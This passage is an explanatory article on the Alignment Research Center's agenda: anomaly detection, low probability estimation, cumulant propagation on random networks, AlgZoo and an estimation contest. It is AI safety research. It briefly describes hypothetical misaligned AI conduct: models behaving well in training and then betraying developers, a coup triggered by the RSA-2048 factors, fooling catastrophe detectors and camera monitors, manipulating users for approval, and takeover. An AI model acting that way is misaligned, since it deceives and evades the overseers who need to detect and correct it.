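- A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, although a clever search might not have to try them all.
- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Leaving out the order to hire them would cancel all of the tampering at once, so the cameras would still agree.
- The thief might also tamper with the cameras. Half of an honest defence would then protect only half of them, and the honest plan would look suspicious. ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

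He also questioned whether betrayal is an anomaly. A model that behaves well in training to gain power later, and then betrays its developers to gain power, acts for the same reason both times.

Christiano's 2026 replies were mainly about finding explanations. In 2022 he had argued that false alarms matter less for deceptive alignment, because developers could have people examine every unfamiliar situation. But for ELK, he considered it essential that the method also work in unfamiliar situations.

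Hilton took a position between the two. He thought the strongest argument for ARC's research was its intermediate goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expected that such a theory would probably be useful for something, even if the detailed plan for anomaly detection had to change. False alarms and brute facts were among the objections that worried him most. At first he hoped the intermediate goal would avoid the problem of brute facts, but after further discussion he conceded that no realistic use in alignment could, because any potentially dangerous model will have learned from real-world data. He still thought the problem would be easier to solve once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

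### A method without a definition

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* says that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Mike Winer writes that nobody has yet turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He couldn't say how it would work and had the impression that none of his colleagues could either, though many remained optimistic. The work was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tried to understand why models achieve a low loss.

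Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. The main plan is to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is low enough. For this, ARC needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. Anomaly detection would need only trusted examples. Without it, someone has to define what it means for the diamond to be safe. Winer thinks this question of what a model should be aligned to is the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

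## Competing with random sampling: ARC's work since 2025

The simplest way to find out how often a model causes catastrophes is to run it on many random inputs and count the catastrophes. This doesn't work if they are very rare. With 10,000 runs, a developer will probably see none, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. But over a billion uses, the first rate would lead to about a thousand catastrophes and the second almost certainly to none. ARC hopes to tell such rates apart by analysing the model's structure, a task it calls low probability estimation. Since 2025 it has pursued the more general aim of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can with the same amount of compute.

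### Rates too low to sample

ARC wants to use such estimates in training. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector C, perhaps a team of AI models that investigates each output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. One process searches for a distribution D of inputs on which the model M is likely to cause a catastrophe, while training changes M to make a catastrophe less likely. Both need to know the average of C(M(x)) for inputs x drawn from D. (A clever enough model might also fool the detector, which is a separate problem.)

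The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose that C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

If three conditions are independent and each occurs in one run in a million, it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see all three occur together. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about a million runs, so three million runs are enough to estimate the joint probability by multiplying the results. But this estimate depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

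David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who criticised its plan for anomaly detection, objects that some of the relevant relations aren't in the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three appearing together would be eight in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and an analysis of the model may not show how strong that tendency is. ARC answers that the estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned about such tendencies. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it leaves the estimates with little everyday use, because a model usually hasn't learned how often people will provoke it.

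The results of the Alignment Research Center's first experiment, in 2024, went against its preferred approach. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares four methods on language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be one particular token. The inputs were random strings, such as hexadecimal characters, or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. The researchers picked tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method a computing budget of about 65,000 runs.

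Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the alteration:

Pr(event) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x)] · 1(event happens on x)

Here p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution. An input that the alteration makes a thousand times more common counts for a thousandth as much. The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, fit a distribution to the model's activations or outputs and use it to estimate the probability of extreme values. The better of the two splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, assumes they are independent, and combines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 real inputs yield 100 million artificial activations.

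Both forms of importance sampling beat both forms of extrapolation, though all four methods beat plain sampling. Matolcsi considers this a negative result for ARC's methods. ARC stayed interested in extrapolation because importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the event, which is sometimes infeasible. ARC's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random.

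Matolcsi doubts that any method could handle realistic questions. He asks how likely ChatGPT is to answer a prompt of ten random words with a reply that is at least 100 words long and ends in "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could estimate their total probability.

Even a correct estimate might be too small to be useful in training. In an old example from Christiano, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and then stages a coup. Any distribution that developers construct beforehand will give those factors an astronomically low probability, so training against the estimate would hardly change the AI's plan. ARC acknowledged the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

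He also argues that the approach may lead back to ELK. If the estimate has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, then developers need the probability that a model waiting for a signal assigns to that signal. Extracting knowledge that a model conceals is more or less the original problem. Matolcsi still saw promise in training models against rough estimates of this kind, using much simpler tools than ARC had in mind.

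### The matching sampling principle

ARC uses random sampling as the standard for judging its estimates. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. Reducing that error to ε² times the variance therefore takes 1/ε² runs, or 10,000 if ε is 0.01. For a model that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error after 10,000 runs is half a percentage point.

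The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that analysis can always do as well. For every architecture M, there should be an estimator G that works for any parameters θ, given a suitable explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of θ. The model takes a context c and an ordinary input x, and G estimates the average output over x. For every ε, it has to meet three conditions:

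- It takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the model.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- It is mechanistic.

The context c prevents π from just containing the answer. Without a context, π could include the average, and G could output that number even if π explained nothing about the model. But π is fixed before c is chosen at random, so it would have to include a separate average for every possible context. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, too many to list, so a short explanation has to describe structure that G can use to work out the answers.

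ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the explanation suggests an average of 0 for a model with 20-bit inputs, and G then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator can count only the inputs it has tried, which gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the model outputs 1 for every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which G needs to get the answer right. ARC also applies the rule inside the model. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, G cannot assume that they are correlated in general. G may still choose at random which inputs to examine.

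This rule discards evidence that is usually good. ARC accepts the loss because training may have produced a model that looks good on the inputs people test and behaves differently elsewhere. ARC also hopes that mechanistic estimates will be much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. An estimator that can match sampling on every model should be able to exploit that structure. On a model whose outputs are mostly accidental, the best mechanistic estimate may be only slightly better than sampling.

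ARC plans to build explanations during training, and its version of the principle for this case is called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E starts from the same seed and builds up π as it follows the training. E may take at most a constant times as long as T, and the error bound has to hold on average over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

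G doesn't have to verify the explanation. Suppose training tries many random sets of parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can record the high average because it followed the search, but there may be no short proof of it from the final parameters.

### Problems with nothing to explain

ARC began with cases where the parameters are random, so there is no learned structure and π can be empty. The first was a geometry problem in which k random directions v₁ to vₖ in n-dimensional space are given, and the task is to estimate the probability that another random direction x is within 90 degrees of all of them. For two directions, the probability is 1/4 if they are at right angles and 1/3 if they are 60 degrees apart.

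The method starts with the constant function 1 and handles one direction at a time, multiplying the current function by another that is 1 for every x within 90 degrees of that direction and 0 for all others. It then replaces the product with the closest low-degree polynomial to keep the calculation manageable. The estimate is the average of the last polynomial. According to ARC, this method competes with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC extended it to other products of random functions, such as the probability that a random logical formula is true and the permanent of a table of random +1s and −1s. ARC has no general solution for directions that come from an uneven distribution or from training.

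ARC then turned to neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights and applying an activation function such as ReLU to each result. The weights are chosen at random. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate that network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

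The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, ARC's extension of covariance propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The method works like this:

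1. Choose K, the highest order of cumulants to track.
2. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
3. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants as weighted sums of the old ones.
4. At each activation function, approximate the function with a series of polynomials and use it to estimate the cumulants of the results, leaving out terms that should be small.
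5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the last layer, and return the estimated averages.

For example, if a neuron in the first layer has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two inputs, their weighted sum has a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the variance is about 0.34. Calculating these values doesn't require running the network. However, the results are no longer normally distributed, so accurate estimates for later layers require higher cumulants.

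In a network 256 neurons wide, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/16. Its square is 1/256 and its cube 1/4,096, so the later terms of the series quickly stop mattering. But a neuron's covariance with itself is around 1 at any width, so its powers don't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore use a different calculation for cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, and for odd K they also track one extra total. When they removed these adjustments, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

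With the adjustments, the squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. A basic version of the algorithm only matches sampling. The faster version stores the cumulants in a compressed form. For K = 3 and a width of 256, this reduces about 17 million numbers to a multiple of 65,536. For a fixed depth, the times needed to reach a squared error of about ε² are

Sampling: proportional to n²/ε²

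Cumulant propagation: proportional to n/ε²

The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of the width. Wu and colleagues prove this for polynomial activation functions and for errors small enough that ε² is at most about 1/n². This comparison leaves out constant factors, which get worse with depth, so the algorithm is guaranteed to be faster only in sufficiently wide networks.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested the algorithm on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the right answers. With two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, they usually outperformed it by a factor of 10 to 100, and in some cases they needed fewer than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations for the same error. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached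 4.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 only above a high threshold, so that the average became a small probability. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. At such low probabilities, estimating from that many samples is less accurate than guessing zero. This improves on the 2024 result, although the networks were random and much simpler than language models.

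The researchers also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. They applied gradient descent to the estimated loss, without running either network on examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the algorithm's guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. The comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised the code.

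### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of training. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder, because training can make a few specific high-order cumulants very important, and the current method would leave them out. The explanation would need a way to identify which ones to track.

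One idea is to describe the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that a trained network can again be treated as a typical random one. This is a kind of compression. For example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, has millions of weights, but a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm could in principle regenerate them, given the random seed. That program would take far too long to run, so the explanation might also need longer programs that run faster. ARC doesn't think the compression idea works quite as stated.

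ARC has made partial progress on one trained case, a network with a single, very wide hidden layer in which training has changed only the second layer of weights. The explanation contains tables of coefficients that describe the function the network computes, and ARC believes E could learn them during training. To turn the coefficients into an estimate, ARC has to sum an infinite series. In 2025 it could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was far larger than the input, and it was looking for a faster method for other cases.

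Much work remains even on very small trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the models that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. An analysis counts as an explanation only if it yields a mechanistic estimate of the model's accuracy.

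| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full explanation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Nearly full explanation, about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding, no competitive estimate |

For the smallest model, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions and checked each one. This gave them the error rate in a few calculations, while measuring it would have taken tens of thousands of samples. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so for the 432-parameter model they looked for meaningful parts instead. They found one neuron that tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others that compute the maximum excluding one earlier number. They used these findings to build a model by hand that was 99% accurate. But they could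 explain only 5 of the trained model's 16 hidden neurons this way, and their approximations weren't good enough to predict its error rate.

The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on this 432-parameter model. Large language models can easily do the same task, so a method that can't explain this small model isn't ready to explain them.

### A contest on deep random networks

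Even the base case is incomplete, because cumulant propagation breaks down in deep networks. In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve it. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC invited entrants to use any method, including sampling, though it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. Each entry had a fixed budget of arithmetic operations per network. AIcrowd multiplied the entry's squared error by the share of the budget it used, counting any share below half as half. Prizes totaled $50,000 for the first phase and $100,000 for the second.

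jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 entrants, reports in *predicting a network without running* that sampling won on the public leaderboard in the first phase. The networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. One team replaced every approximation in the standard analytic method with the exact value, and calculated that this version would still have placed only about fifth.

The leading methods sampled systematically. Several teams used a set of 66,048 inputs spread as evenly as possible over all directions. Others identified the neurons that are nearly always on or off and used their budget on the rest. The organisers removed two entries with implausibly good scores.

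A better mechanistic algorithm may exist, so these results don't refute the matching sampling principle, but they show that ARC was more confident about the best algorithms than the known methods justified. The shape of the networks also mattered a great deal. When jamesrahenry compared simple versions of the two approaches, analysis beat sampling up to a depth of about 24 layers at a width of 64, and at a width of 1,024 it was still ahead beyond 48 layers. This agrees with ARC's finding that width helps its methods. At the shape used in the first phase, the two approaches performed almost exactly equally.

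The official ranking depends on a further test with networks that entrants haven't seen. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says that the first phase's test was still in progress when the second phase began. The second phase closed to entries on 17 October 2026. Separate prizes reward ideas, and the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

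ARC also wanted to see how much of this work AI could do. According to nearly all the write-ups from the last weeks of the first phase, AI agents ran most of the experiments under human direction. One person wrote an 82-page report without ever opening a code editor.

### Real data and something to align to

So far ARC has worked mostly with inputs from distributions that it can write down, such as a normal distribution. A deployed model receives questions from people, and developers can only learn facts such as how often people ask for homework help by observing real questions. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples because nobody has optimised the real world to mislead developers.

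A simple case shows how this could still beat plain sampling. Suppose inputs are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and an unknown average, which is actually 0, and a model outputs 1 whenever the input is above 2. This happens 2.3% of the time. With 100 samples, counting the 1s gives a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points. Using the same samples to estimate the average input, and then calculating the probability from it, gives an error of about 0.5 points. But the calculation relies on knowing the shape of the distribution. If extreme inputs are more common than in a normal distribution, the answer will be wrong, much as Matolcsi's example fails if unkind prompts tend to be untrue. ARC has spent little time on the problem but now regards it as a set of well-defined technical questions.

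Winer called the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the plan. One proposal is an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their later judgment. Such an AI might get a favorable judgment by influencing users instead of earning it. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods would have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, which is the same problem as in the SmartVault example.

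### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He considers ARC's approach the most promising backup if they do, and describes it as two bets.

The first is a broad form of the no-coincidence principle, that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Nobody has such an explanation for a language model. Christiano can give GPT-5.6 random maths problems and see that it solves most of them, but he can't predict its success rate by analysing how it works. He believes language models differ from better-understood systems only in complexity, and thinks this bet is very likely to turn out to be right.

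The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand, so perhaps gradient descent could explain what gradient descent has found. Christiano gives this less than an even chance. *AlgZoo* is a reason for doubt, because training a 432-parameter network takes very little computation, yet ARC's researchers have worked hard to explain one and haven't finished. They were working largely by hand, though, and the bet concerns an automatic method that doesn't exist yet.

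Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, and applying them to models trained on real-world data. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

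In the comments, Christiano described what success would look like. Developers could ask how likely an investigation would be to uncover something terrible, and the estimate would rise sharply when the model began trying to take over, although no explanation would ever include the words "is trying to take over". This fails if the takeover is so thorough that no investigation would reveal it. For that case, Christiano wants to define things like the presence of a diamond as whatever causes the regularities that people observe, an approach he called "far from a complete story".

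One reader called the plan a bet on P = NP (which would mean that any solution that is easy to check is also easy to find) and was confident it would fail. Christiano agreed it might fail but said it had little to do with P versus NP. Another reader argued that even a complete account of a model's computation wouldn't show which parts matter for alignment, because that depends on people's intentions and circumstances outside the model. A third pointed out that compact explanations of how AI systems think could help people build more capable ones.

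Christiano said that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone. One commenter replied that a new tool had already calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights, but kept the code private. ARC is looking for methods that could work on models of any size, and Christiano said it is prepared to abandon any that don't scale as well as training.
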